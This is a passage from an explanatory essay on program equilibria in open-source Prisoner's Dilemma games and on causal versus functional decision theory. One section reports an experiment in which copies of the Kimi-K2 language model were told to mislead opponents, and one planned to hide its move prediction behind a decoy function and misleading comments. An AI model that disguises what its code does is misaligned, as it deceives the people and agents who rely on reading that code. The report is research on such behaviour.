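To see which equilibrium a population would reach, Duclaux and colleagues use replicator dynamics, a standard model of evolution in games. Programs meet at random, and those that earn more than average become more common. If program $i$ has a share $x_i$ of the population and earns $f_i$ on average, and $\bar f$ is the average payoff in the whole population, then its share changes at the rate

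$$\dot{x}_i = x_i\,(f_i-\bar f).$$

The researchers started 1,000 simulated populations with random mixtures of the eight programs. All of them ended in full cooperation. CooperateBot, DUPOC and TitForTatBot survived together in 955 of them, and DUPOC was the only survivor in eight. DUPOC made up at least 15% of the final population in every run.

These results suggest that evolution can solve part of the equilibrium selection problem. DefectBot against DefectBot is still an equilibrium, but DUPOC can invade a population of DefectBots. Both programs get 0 in every pairing except DUPOC against its own copy, so a few DUPOCs do slightly better than average and spread. DUPOC spreads slowly while it is rare. If its share is $d$, it gets an average of $2d$, so its share grows at about $2d^2$. Starting from one in a billion, DUPOC would need about 500 million units of time to become common.

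However, the model doesn't cover the choice between unequal agreements, because none of its eight programs resembles the tilted program, which is designed to get more than an equal share.

### How the results depend on the programs and on failed searches

Duclaux and colleagues repeated the experiment with other sets of programs. Removing CUPOD changed little. They then added two trolls to the original eight programs, CupodTrollBot and DupocTrollBot, the second of which defects only against opponents that it can prove are DUPOC. With these additions, 97.5% of populations reached full cooperation. DupocTrollBot cooperates with DefectBot, which earns 3 from it, but defects against DUPOC, which earns 0. This lets DefectBot spread at DUPOC's expense, and in 23 populations defection was still universal when the simulation stopped. When the researchers also added CIMCIC and DIMDID, every population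 reached full cooperation again. DupocTrollBot cooperates with CIMCIC because it checks only whether its opponent is DUPOC.

The outcomes of two of the 36 pairings among the original eight programs also depend on the open question about failed searches. DBot and EBot both cooperate with DUPOC because DUPOC defects against DefectBot. The main results assume that DUPOC can't prove within its budget that either program will cooperate, so it exploits both by defecting.

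Under the opposite assumption, DUPOC cooperates with both, and two more partly cooperative equilibria appear. Of the 1,000 populations, 959 reach full cooperation, and the other 41 are still at full defection when the simulation stops. So with full visibility, most populations become cooperative under either assumption.

### How much visibility cooperation needs

For partial visibility, Duclaux and colleagues adapt each of the eight programs to uncertain signals. The adapted program adds up the probabilities of the possible opponents with which the original would cooperate, and cooperates if the total is at least $\alpha$, a number that measures its caution.

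For example, suppose the signal gives DefectBot a probability of 30% and assigns the other 70% to programs with which DUPOC cooperates. An adapted DUPOC cooperates if $\alpha$ is 0.6 but not if it is 0.8. If the opponent is DefectBot, the version with $\alpha = 0.6$ gets −1. The adapted DUPOC is therefore exploitable even with a sound proof system, because its proofs may be about programs other than its opponent.

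The signals give more probability to programs that resemble the real opponent. The researchers measure resemblance both by counting the opponents against which two programs act differently and by comparing the structure of their source code. They define transparency as the fraction of the initial uncertainty about the opponent that the signal removes on average. With eight equally likely programs, the initial uncertainty is three bits, so a transparency of 0.48 leaves an average of 1.56 bits, about as much as in a choice among three equally likely programs.

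They varied transparency from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. For each level of caution in the table, full cooperation first became an equilibrium at the transparency shown and remained one at every higher transparency tested.

| Caution ($\alpha$) | Threshold when signals reflect behaviour | Threshold when signals reflect code |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
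| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The change at each threshold is abrupt. When caution is 0.8 and signals reflect behaviour, every equilibrium at a transparency of 0.47 is mutual defection. At 0.48, full cooperation is an equilibrium and every simulated population reaches it. Below the thresholds, populations generally end in mutual defection, but in three narrow ranges they cycle among CUPOD, DUPOC, EBot and TitForTatBot, with both players cooperating in about a fifth of games.

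Full caution requires full visibility because a signal gives every program some probability unless it identifies the opponent exactly. Each of the six programs that respond to their opponent defects against at least one of the eight, so the total probability of the opponents it would cooperate with never reaches 1, and it always defects. CooperateBot and DefectBot ignore the signal, so the game is again the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma.

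The other thresholds depend on how programs use the signals. A program resembles itself most closely, so the signal always makes the opponent's real program the most likely one, even when transparency is low. A program that assumed it was facing the most likely opponent would therefore always be right, and two DUPOCs with this rule could cooperate at any transparency above zero. The adapted programs can't do this because they only add up probabilities. The thresholds therefore show how much visibility is needed only for programs that use this more cautious method.

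The undetectable-deviations theorem can't explain the defection below the thresholds either. It allows at most four different signals among eight programs, but here all eight have different behaviour-based signals whenever transparency is above zero.

The thresholds also depend on the assumption about failed searches. If DUPOC can prove that DBot and EBot will cooperate, high transparency still leads to full cooperation. But at the higher levels of caution, full cooperation is also possible in some ranges of low transparency, disappears as transparency rises, and returns as it rises further. Making programs more visible could therefore destroy a cooperative equilibrium. Duclaux and colleagues leave open the question of when greater transparency preserves the outcomes possible with less.

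### Language models as readers and writers of programs

Even when code is fully visible, a player may not understand it. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Swadesh Sistla and Max Kleiman-Weiner tested language models' understanding by giving them the code of 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asking whether each strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates.

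The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 87.6% of the time. When the researchers replaced the names in the code with meaningless strings, its accuracy fell only to 84.2%, so it wasn't relying mainly on familiar names such as "Tit for Tat". Reasoning step by step helped some models a lot, raising Mistral Small's accuracy, for example, from 40.2% to 79.7%. Models did worse on strategies that randomise. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, and more capable ones have since appeared.

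The task is easier than predicting what DUPOC does against its copy. The strategies respond to earlier moves and don't read their opponent's code, so a model can follow the ten rounds one at a time. Good results on this test don't show that a model could find a Löbian argument.

In a second experiment, two copies of the model Kimi-K2 competed over ten stages. At each stage, both wrote a program, and the programs played ten rounds of a game. Before writing, each copy could see the opponent's previous program and all earlier results. The programs could also read each other's current code while playing. The researchers told some copies to maximise their score, some to do so as cooperatively as possible, and some to mislead the opponent where this would help. They ran each pairing ten times.

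The programs used their opponent's code most at the first stage and much less afterwards. But another model judged only 9.9% of the later programs to be independent of the opponent's previous program. The copies of Kimi-K2 read each other's code between stages and wrote programs that mostly responded to moves. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the programs became simpler as the copies settled on variants of tit for tat.

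The deceptive copies didn't do much better than their opponents. One of them was playing the Coin Game, in which two players move around a grid collecting coins and can hurt each other by taking coins of the other's colour. It planned to predict its opponent's next move and hide this behind a decoy function and misleading comments. Its program predicts the opponent's move but contains neither the decoy nor the misleading comments.

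*Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* then applies replicator dynamics to the three kinds of instruction. In the Coin Game, the copies that simply maximised their score took over the population. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of cooperative copies and a population of deceptive copies were both stable. The paper describes these results as approximate program equilibria, but the test is much weaker than Tennenholtz's definition because it compares the average scores of only three instructions, not of every program a designer could submit.

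The experiment also can't show how much visible code contributed to cooperation, because the researchers didn't compare their results with a version in which the code was hidden. Tit for tat can support cooperation in repeated games without visible code. The researchers cite a 2020 study by Hutter in which transparent players trained by reinforcement learning failed to reach cooperative equilibria.

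Their last experiment comes closer to the idea behind CliqueBot. The model DeepSeek-V3 wrote pairs of programs meant to cooperate with similar opponents, without agreeing on a text in advance. Over ten 20-round games, the programs cooperated on 85.5% of their moves. After a round in which both cooperated, they cooperated again 305 times out of 306.

This does not establish that programs can recognise each other despite differences in their code, because the instructions also recommended cooperating at first and suggested tit for tat as a fallback if the comparison was inconclusive. Two programs that followed this advice would cooperate throughout, however poor their measure of similarity. A better test would pair them with a program that looks similar but defects.

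## Whether to judge the act or the algorithm

A designer chooses a program before the opponent reads its code, and the program chooses an action afterward. Decision theorists disagree about which of these choices a theory of rationality should judge, and about how to assess cases where the best program to submit takes an action that looks irrational.

### Causal decision theory for designers

Causal decision theory applies unchanged to the designer's choice, because the choice of program helps cause the opponent's action. On this view, a program game is an ordinary game with unusually many actions, one for each program, and the surprising results about DUPOC and CUPOD describe what those actions cause.

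This doesn't help an agent that is itself the program. A program that uses causal decision theory to choose its action defects once its opponent has read its code, because defecting is again the dominant choice. An opponent that can follow this reasoning also defects, and both get 0.

Under causal decision theory, a program that could rewrite itself before the opponent read it should do so, for example by turning into DUPOC. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) count this against the theory. They doubt that under the right account of rational choice, agents should abandon that account as soon as they expect to deal with a predictor. Some causal decision theorists, such as Simon Burgess and James Joyce, accept the result and hold that this kind of inconsistency over time is rational.

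Another of Yudkowsky and Soares's cases is harder to accept, and it doesn't involve rewriting. In an old story, a man meets Death in Damascus and flees to Aleppo, where Death had planned to meet him all along. Suppose Death has perfectly predicted where an agent will be tomorrow and will go there. The agent values survival at \$1,000,000, and fleeing costs \$1,000. Death will be waiting in whichever city the agent chooses, so the agent should stay and save the money.

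Causal decision theory holds Death's location fixed while the agent compares the two cities. If $p$ is the probability that Death will be in Damascus, the values are

$$\text{stay: } 1{,}000{,}000(1-p), \qquad \text{flee: } 1{,}000{,}000\,p-1{,}000.$$

An agent who leans towards staying takes this as a sign that Death will be in Damascus and so prefers to flee, while one who leans towards fleeing prefers to stay for the same reason. Joyce's solution is for the agent to settle on the probability of staying that makes the two options equally good. Here that is 0.5005, and each option then seems to be worth \$499,500.

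Suppose someone offers the agent, for \$1, a coin so random that even Death can't predict it. Letting the coin pick the city gives a real 50% chance of survival. But the causal calculation also values the coin at \$499,500, so the agent refuses to pay the \$1 and dies. Death behaves like a program in Matching Pennies that runs its opponent's code and shows the same side. The agent knows Death will match its choice, but it compares its options as if the match were a coincidence.

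The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, who refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a journal, replies in *On Functional Decision Theory* that most causal decision theorists would deny that their theory gets such cases wrong.

### Useful dispositions and irrational acts

David Gauthier tried to show that cooperating can be rational even at the moment of acting. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), he contrasts a *straightforward maximiser*, who always takes the action with the highest expected payoff, with a *constrained maximiser*, who cooperates with people she expects to cooperate and defects against the rest. He argues that becoming a constrained maximiser is rational, and that actions that express a rational disposition are also rational.

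Gauthier thought people were translucent, so that others can often tell what they are disposed to do. A short calculation shows how much translucency his argument needs. Let $r$ be the proportion of constrained maximisers in the population and $p$ the probability that two of them recognise each other and cooperate. Let $q$ be the probability that a straightforward maximiser fools a constrained one and exploits her. With the payoffs used here, a constrained maximiser averages $2rp-(1-r)q$ and a straightforward one averages $3rq$. The constrained maximiser does better when

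$$\frac{p}{q} > 1+\frac{1}{2r}.$$

Recognition has to be more than twice as likely as deception if half the population are constrained maximisers, and more than six times as likely if only a tenth are. DUPOC easily meets this condition when it can recognise its own kind, because no defector can fool it, so the probability of deception, $q$, is zero.

The calculation holds $r$ fixed while one person chooses. Franssen (1994) objects in *Constrained maximization reconsidered* that Gauthier's argument may therefore apply only to a single chooser who joins a population of simple rule-followers. If everyone is choosing, $r$ depends on what they choose. When nobody else is a constrained maximiser, becoming one brings an average of $-q$, so a population of straightforward maximisers is also stable.

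Derek Parfit accepted that a disposition could be worth having but denied that this makes acting on it rational. In *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* (2001), he imagines two transparent people on a desert island. One has become a threat-fulfiller and tries to enslave the other by regularly threatening to explode a bomb. The victim would be safer as someone who visibly ignores threats.

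Suppose the victim acquires this disposition and the bomber makes a threat anyway, by mistake. Ignoring the threat will now get both of them killed. Gauthier's principle implies that ignoring it is rational, because the disposition was the best one to acquire. On Parfit's view, the victim had good reason to become irrational in this way, but ignoring the threat is still irrational.

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher William MacAskill suggests a similar division, applying causal decision theory separately to acts, characters and rules. Defecting can then be the right act in a Prisoner's Dilemma even though the right sort of person to be is one who cooperates. He compares this to chess, where checkmate determines who has won, but a player who wants to win follows rules of thumb, such as not bringing the queen out too early.

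This division is consistent, but it gives a running program little guidance. A person with a cooperative disposition can still waver when the time comes, but DUPOC can't depart from its code. A version that sometimes defected after proving that its opponent would cooperate would have different code, which the opponent would read. Cooperating after finding such a proof is part of what makes DUPOC worth submitting, and a program that defected because this act was judged irrational would lose the benefit of its design.

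Schwarz proposes getting cooperation without irrational acts by changing what the agent wants. If each player in the Prisoner's Dilemma values the other's payoff as much as their own, mutual cooperation is worth 4 to each, one-sided defection is worth 2, and mutual defection is worth 0, so cooperating dominates. Likewise, an agent proud enough to prefer ruin to paying a blackmailer follows its own preferences when it refuses to pay. Schwarz would build agents like these for a world like ours. In a program game, though, unconditional concern for others makes a program cooperate with DefectBot, which lowers its designer's payoff by 1. The designer would still need to make cooperation conditional to some degree, as DUPOC does.

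### Whether players can be transparent

Ken Binmore had suggested studying players with their Gödel numbers written on their foreheads, but he didn't think that real people resemble them. Gauthier assumes that people can commit themselves to a disposition and that others can see it. Binmore called this the "transparent disposition fallacy". The Prisoner's Dilemma gives players neither ability. If they have both, they are playing a larger game that begins with a visible commitment, so it isn't surprising that they can cooperate. People also have a reason to fake any sign of trustworthiness that others reward.

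The rules of the program game provide what Gauthier had to assume. A designer can't change the program after submitting it, and the computer shows the opponent the code that will run. Tennenholtz's theorem therefore doesn't answer Binmore, because it doesn't show how players without these abilities could acquire them. The theorem about undetectable deviations supports Binmore. If players can replace their programs with lookalikes that act differently, every pure equilibrium of the Prisoner's Dilemma is mutual defection again.

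Critch and colleagues argue that ordinary game theory depends on transparency too. The definition of a Nash equilibrium gives neither player a reason to expect the other to play their equilibrium strategy. Suppose a mediator recommends an equilibrium to two people who will play once. Each has a reason to follow the recommendation if they expect the other to. But player 1 may worry that player 2 will choose something safer, and change their own choice in response. Player 2 can foresee this and change theirs too.

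More discussion may or may not bring the players' beliefs into agreement, at the recommended equilibrium or another one. If it does, each player can accurately predict what the other will do. Critch and colleagues ask why players who understand each other this well shouldn't use the same channel to reveal commitments, and so do better than the Nash equilibrium. They have in mind institutions and software that can change their own internal rules and show others the changes.

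The argument works well for games with several equilibria, such as Chicken, where a player needs to know what the other expects. It is weakest for the Prisoner's Dilemma, the example Critch and colleagues use. Defecting is the best response to either move in that game, so two players can reach the Nash equilibrium without knowing anything about each other. Correctly predicting an action also takes less information than verifying a rule. A player may be sure that the other will defect but be unable to check a promise such as "I will cooperate if you will".

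### Choosing an algorithm's output

Yudkowsky and Soares propose functional decision theory, under which an agent should treat its decision as the output of a mathematical function and ask which output would have the best results. The same function may run in several places, such as a copy of the agent or a predictor's model of it. When the agent considers a different output, it supposes that the output changes in all these places.

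Their first example is a Prisoner's Dilemma between psychological twins in separate rooms, who know that they reason in the same way. Each gets \$1,000,000 if both cooperate and \$1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets \$1,001,000 and the cooperator gets nothing. Under causal decision theory, each defects because neither can influence the other, and each gets \$1,000. An agent who follows functional decision theory expects its twin to reach the same conclusion it does, so it compares the \$1,000,000 from mutual cooperation with the \$1,000 from mutual defection and cooperates.

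The case is clearest when the twins are deterministic programs with the same code and the same input. They can't act differently, so two of the four outcomes are impossible. The dominance argument compares defecting and cooperating while holding the twin's action fixed, and each comparison includes one impossible outcome. A causal decision theorist can accept this and still insist that the agent has no influence over the twin, and that whichever action the twin takes, an agent who could have done otherwise would have gained \$1,000 by defecting.

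Yudkowsky and Soares call the relation between the twins *subjunctive dependence*. Two working calculators on opposite sides of the world both show 7336 for 6288 + 1048 because they compute the same sum, though neither affects the other. A correlation that doesn't come from a shared computation isn't subjunctive dependence. In the smoking lesion problem, an imaginary lesion makes people enjoy smoking and gives them cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. Under functional decision theory, the agent can smoke, because the lesion doesn't compute the agent's decision.

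To show that predictors and lesions differ, Yudkowsky offers a causal decision theorist two binding commitments. She would accept a commitment to take a single box in Newcomb's problem that starts before the prediction, because it makes the million more likely. She would refuse a commitment not to smoke, even though it starts before any cancer spreads, because it does nothing for her health.

Functional decision theory also applies to agents who have already seen the prediction. In a transparent version of Newcomb's problem, the agent can see into both boxes, and the predictor puts \$1 million in the second box only if it expects the agent to see the money and still take only that box. The theory tells an agent who sees the million to leave the \$1,000 in the first box. Parfit's hitchhiker problem has the same structure. A driver will rescue someone from the desert only if she expects to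 receive \$1,000 on reaching the city. Once there, the passenger gains nothing by paying, but a driver who can detect that a passenger won't pay will leave him to die.

Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version of functional decision theory in which the agent chooses a whole policy, as in updateless decision theory. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020), published in a philosophy journal, defends functional decision theory using counterexamples to both of its main rivals.

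A running program could use this method against DUPOC, which tries to prove what the program will output. If the program supposes that it cooperates, DUPOC can find a proof of this and cooperate, provided the proof is short enough. If the program supposes that it defects, DUPOC finds no proof of cooperation and defects. The program compares the payoffs, 2 and 0, and cooperates. The method cannot get CliqueBot to cooperate, because CliqueBot defects against any text but its own, whichever output the program supposes. The program therefore defects too.

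### A bomb in plain view

MacAskill's best-known objection is a case in which the agent can see that following functional decision theory will kill it. There are two open boxes. Left contains a bomb that will burn the agent to death, and Right is empty but costs \$100 to take. A predictor, long dead, simulated the agent and put a bomb in Left only if the simulation chose Right. The predictor errs once in a trillion trillion cases, and it left a note saying it predicted Right. The agent will never meet another predictor or another person.

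Functional decision theory recommends Left. If the agent's algorithm outputs Left, the simulation almost certainly did too, so there is no bomb and the agent saves \$100. MacAskill thinks any acceptable theory must satisfy a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, which requires an agent who is certain of each action's payoff to choose the action with the highest one. Because the agent can see the bomb, he thinks it should take Right.

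The argument on the other side is that Left is the better policy on average unless the agent values its life at more than $10^{26}$ dollars. An agent whose policy is Left pays nothing and dies with probability $10^{-24}$, while one whose policy is Right always pays \$100.

Abram Demski defends this way of judging the case in the discussion under MacAskill's essay. He argues that a decision problem should include how agents come to be in it, and that we should judge agents by how well they do in that larger problem. MacAskill worried that this would make agents ignore what they learn. For example, an agent who once expected to like avocado more than hummus would keep choosing avocado even after tasting both and preferring hummus. Demski replies that a policy can assign a different action to each thing the agent might learn, and that "choose whichever you turn out to like" scores better than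 "choose avocado" even when judged before the tasting.

Another participant points out that the answer depends on what the simulated agent sees. If the simulated agent sees no bomb, a real agent who sees one knows that it isn't in the simulation and can take Right without affecting the prediction. The two sides disagree only if the simulated agent also sees a bomb in Left. That version resembles a program game in which the opponent runs a program on a made-up input that the program can't distinguish from the real one.

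Schwarz finds functional decision theory's recommendation equally unacceptable in a more ordinary case. A blackmail victim can avoid ruin by paying \$1 once, and will face no further threats. Under the theory, refusing may be the right choice, because people who refuse are less likely to be blackmailed. Schwarz answers that this victim is already being blackmailed, so avoiding blackmail is no longer an option. He admits that neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises.

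In another of his cases, a man knows that having children would make him miserable. He believes that his father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If the theory recommended having no children, the man would probably not exist, and he would rather be miserable than not exist. So the theory recommends that he have children. He accepts a miserable life because of what the theory would have recommended to his father, even though his own disposition had no effect on his father.

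### When two programs run the same algorithm

Applying functional decision theory requires knowing which other processes would change along with the agent's output. MacAskill argues that this question may have no objective answer. He imagines a foreign calculator that puts a minus sign in front of its answer exactly when an ordinary one wouldn't. The two calculators compute different functions if the sign means "negative", but the same function in different notation if people in that country use the sign to mean "positive". The physical process is the same under both readings, so whether it matches the agent's algorithm seems to depend on how we interpret it.

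Program games remove part of this difficulty. The payoff table fixes which output counts as cooperating, so nobody can relabel a program's C as a D, but it doesn't fix how to classify the computation between input and output. Adding a comment to CliqueBot leaves its instructions unchanged, and most people would say the algorithm is the same. A program that finds DUPOC's text in a stored list and returns C gives the same answer as one that proves DUPOC will cooperate, but the two share almost none of their computation. Under Barasz and colleagues' definition of behavioural equivalence, two programs are equivalent if they provably act alike against every opponent. This would settle some cases, but twins in a single Prisoner's Dilemma need to match only in that game, and the definition doesn't take into account how the programs reach their answers.

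A predictor can also forecast the agent's choice without running anything like the agent's algorithm. MacAskill imagines one that knows only that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both. On the most natural reading, functional decision theory treats this as a mere correlation and recommends taking both boxes. Demski suggested that the theory's defenders could accept that recommendation. MacAskill replies that the theory then loses much of its appeal, because the case for taking one box never seemed to depend on how the predictor made its forecast.

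He adds that there is no sharp line between a correlation and a prediction. A physical process might put money in the box directly, or an observer might inspect the process and then fill the box. As the observer became more sophisticated, the advice would at some point switch from taking two boxes to taking one, and it is hard to believe that such a small change in the observer could matter so much.

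Even when the copies are easy to identify, the agent needs the counterfactuals about impossible outputs discussed earlier. Schwarz notes that mathematicians make impossible suppositions to derive contradictions from them. If everything follows from a supposition, the agent can't use it to predict an outcome, which is also the problem with spurious counterfactuals. He also asks how much else should stay the same when the function's output is supposed to be different. If a change in its output in one decision problem might also change its outputs in others, the theory could recommend an action in the first problem because of its benefits in the others.

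Yudkowsky and Soares agree that they have no satisfactory account of such suppositions. They consider the gap technical, since mathematicians reason comfortably about unproved statements that may turn out to be impossible. Schwarz suggests supposing instead that "I am the kind of agent who chooses this action in this problem," which is easier because it could be true of some possible agent and so involves no contradiction. This change would also bring the theory closer to Gauthier's and to a "disposition-based" decision theory that Justin Fisher had already proposed.

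### Evidence and superrationality

Evidential decision theory gives a simpler reason to cooperate with a twin: one's own cooperation is good evidence that the twin cooperates too. This reasoning doesn't require an account of algorithms or any impossible suppositions. Its weakness is that an agent may give something up to take an action that is evidence of a good outcome but does nothing to bring it about.

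Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate this with a homeowner who may have termites, which would cost her \$1,000,000. An honest and perfect predictor finds out whether she has them. It sends her a letter demanding \$1,000 only if she has no termites and will pay, or has termites and won't pay. Once the letter arrives, paying proves that the house is safe, so an evidential agent pays. But paying doesn't affect whether she has termites. Anyone who can create such correlations could take money from an evidential agent.

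An evidential agent also loses its reason to cooperate once it knows what the other player will do. For the same reason, it takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem when it can see the million, and in Parfit's hitchhiker it never pays the driver after reaching the city. A program that works out its opponent's action before choosing its own likewise has no evidential reason to cooperate.

Douglas Hofstadter's *superrationality* (1983) assumes that perfectly rational thinkers who face the same problem must reach the same answer. In a symmetric game, both players therefore make the same choice, and each should pick the one that gives the best result when both make it. *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (Fourny, 2017) extends the idea to games without symmetry, as long as no player is indifferent between two outcomes and no one randomises. Fourny assumes that the players are rational and predict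 each other correctly in every possible world, including worlds in which they choose differently. A player therefore cannot assume that the other's strategy would stay the same if they changed their own.

Fourny's method repeatedly removes outcomes that give some player less than they could guarantee. In the Prisoner's Dilemma used here, each player can guarantee 0 by defecting, which rules out the two outcomes where one player gets −1. In the two that remain, (C,C) and (D,D), cooperating guarantees 2 and defecting guarantees 0, so the method also removes (D,D), leaving only mutual cooperation.

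One of his asymmetric games shows how far this departs from the usual reasoning.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **D** | 6, 8 | 1, 2 | 4, 4 |
| **E** | 3, 1 | 0, 7 | 2, 3 |
| **F** | 7, 0 | 8, 5 | 5, 6 |

F is the row player's best reply to every column, and the only Nash equilibrium is (F,C), which pays Row 5 and Column 6. Row can guarantee 5 and Column can guarantee 3, so the first round of elimination leaves (D,A), (F,B) and (F,C). Among these, Row can guarantee 6 by playing D, and Column can guarantee 8 by playing A, so only (D,A) survives. Both players do better there than in the Nash equilibrium, although Row is playing a dominated strategy.

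Fourny proves that such an equilibrium is unique when it exists, and that no other outcome is better for both players. But it doesn't always exist. In Chicken with the payoffs used earlier, the first round removes only the crash. In the second round, each driver can guarantee 4 by going straight. No outcome gives 4 to both, so none remains, and perfect prediction doesn't determine which driver should give way.

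Fourny notes that the players only have to believe that they predict each other perfectly. This is enough when both believe it, but a player who wrongly believes it and meets DefectBot will cooperate and get −1. DUPOC avoids this by looking for a proof before it cooperates.

### Whether doing well is a fair test

Yudkowsky and Soares defend functional decision theory mainly by its results. They expect people who follow it to get more of what they want, and they ask why anyone would hope that a beloved daughter followed a theory that left her worse off.

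Which theory does better depends on which agents we compare. In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time and everyone takes both boxes when the second box is empty.

| Choice on seeing the million | Payoff for those who see it | Average for everyone who takes part |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | \$1,000,000 | \$990,010 |
| Take both | \$1,001,000 | \$11,000 |

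Causal decision theorists can point to the middle column, because it compares people who face the same choice, while defenders of functional decision theory can point to the last, because the way people choose affects which choice they face. Schwarz thinks the better test is how well a theory does in a wide range of decision problems, however people got into them. He accepts that the comparison in the last column makes sense for an engineer who wants to build an agent that does well over its lifetime. A designer in a program game is in the same position as that engineer.

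Even an engineer cannot choose a theory that wins everywhere, since someone might punish agents for using it. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore claim success only in "fair" problems, where the outcome depends only on how the agent behaves in that problem. The definitions of a fair opponent discussed earlier show how much the wording matters. Causal decision theorists can object that Newcomb's problem is unfair by this standard, because the payoff also depends on what is already in the box. MacAskill concludes that appealing to fair problems begs the question, since each side measures success in a way that favours its own theory.

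Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they can't yet define fairness precisely. They give the example of a game that punishes anyone who acts the same way as a copy of a particular agent. That agent always loses, although the rule depends only on actions.

### What an agent can choose when it acts

The other main disagreement is about what an agent can choose at the moment of decision. Causal decision theorists hold that an agent can choose only its physical action and can't affect anything that has already happened, such as a prediction or the opponent's reading of its code. To them, treating the output of one's algorithm as a choice looks like claiming control over mathematics and the past.

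Yudkowsky and Soares answer that a deterministic causal agent has the same problem. Only one action is physically possible for it, yet it deliberates by imagining others. If that is acceptable, they argue, so is imagining a different output from a function that has only one possible output. They also accuse causal decision theorists of imagining an impossible case in which the agent's body does one thing while its decision function outputs another. Schwarz denies this. When causal decision theorists imagine the agent taking one box, he says, they also imagine that it decided to do so. The only thing they leave unchanged is the contents of the box.

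That reply removes the charge of impossibility when the predictor can be wrong. It doesn't help with a deterministic twin, whose decision can't differ from the agent's. Holding the twin's action fixed while varying the agent's means imagining that the same code produces two different results from the same input.

The disagreement can also affect what an agent does. A causal agent in a program game, like the one whose code the blackmailer had copied, can't change an old copy of its code by rewriting itself. It may rewrite itself to cooperate with opponents who read its new code, but it will keep defecting against an opponent with the old copy, who can foresee this and defects too. An agent that follows functional decision theory can cooperate with both kinds of opponent without rewriting itself, if they can predict its decision and will cooperate in return.
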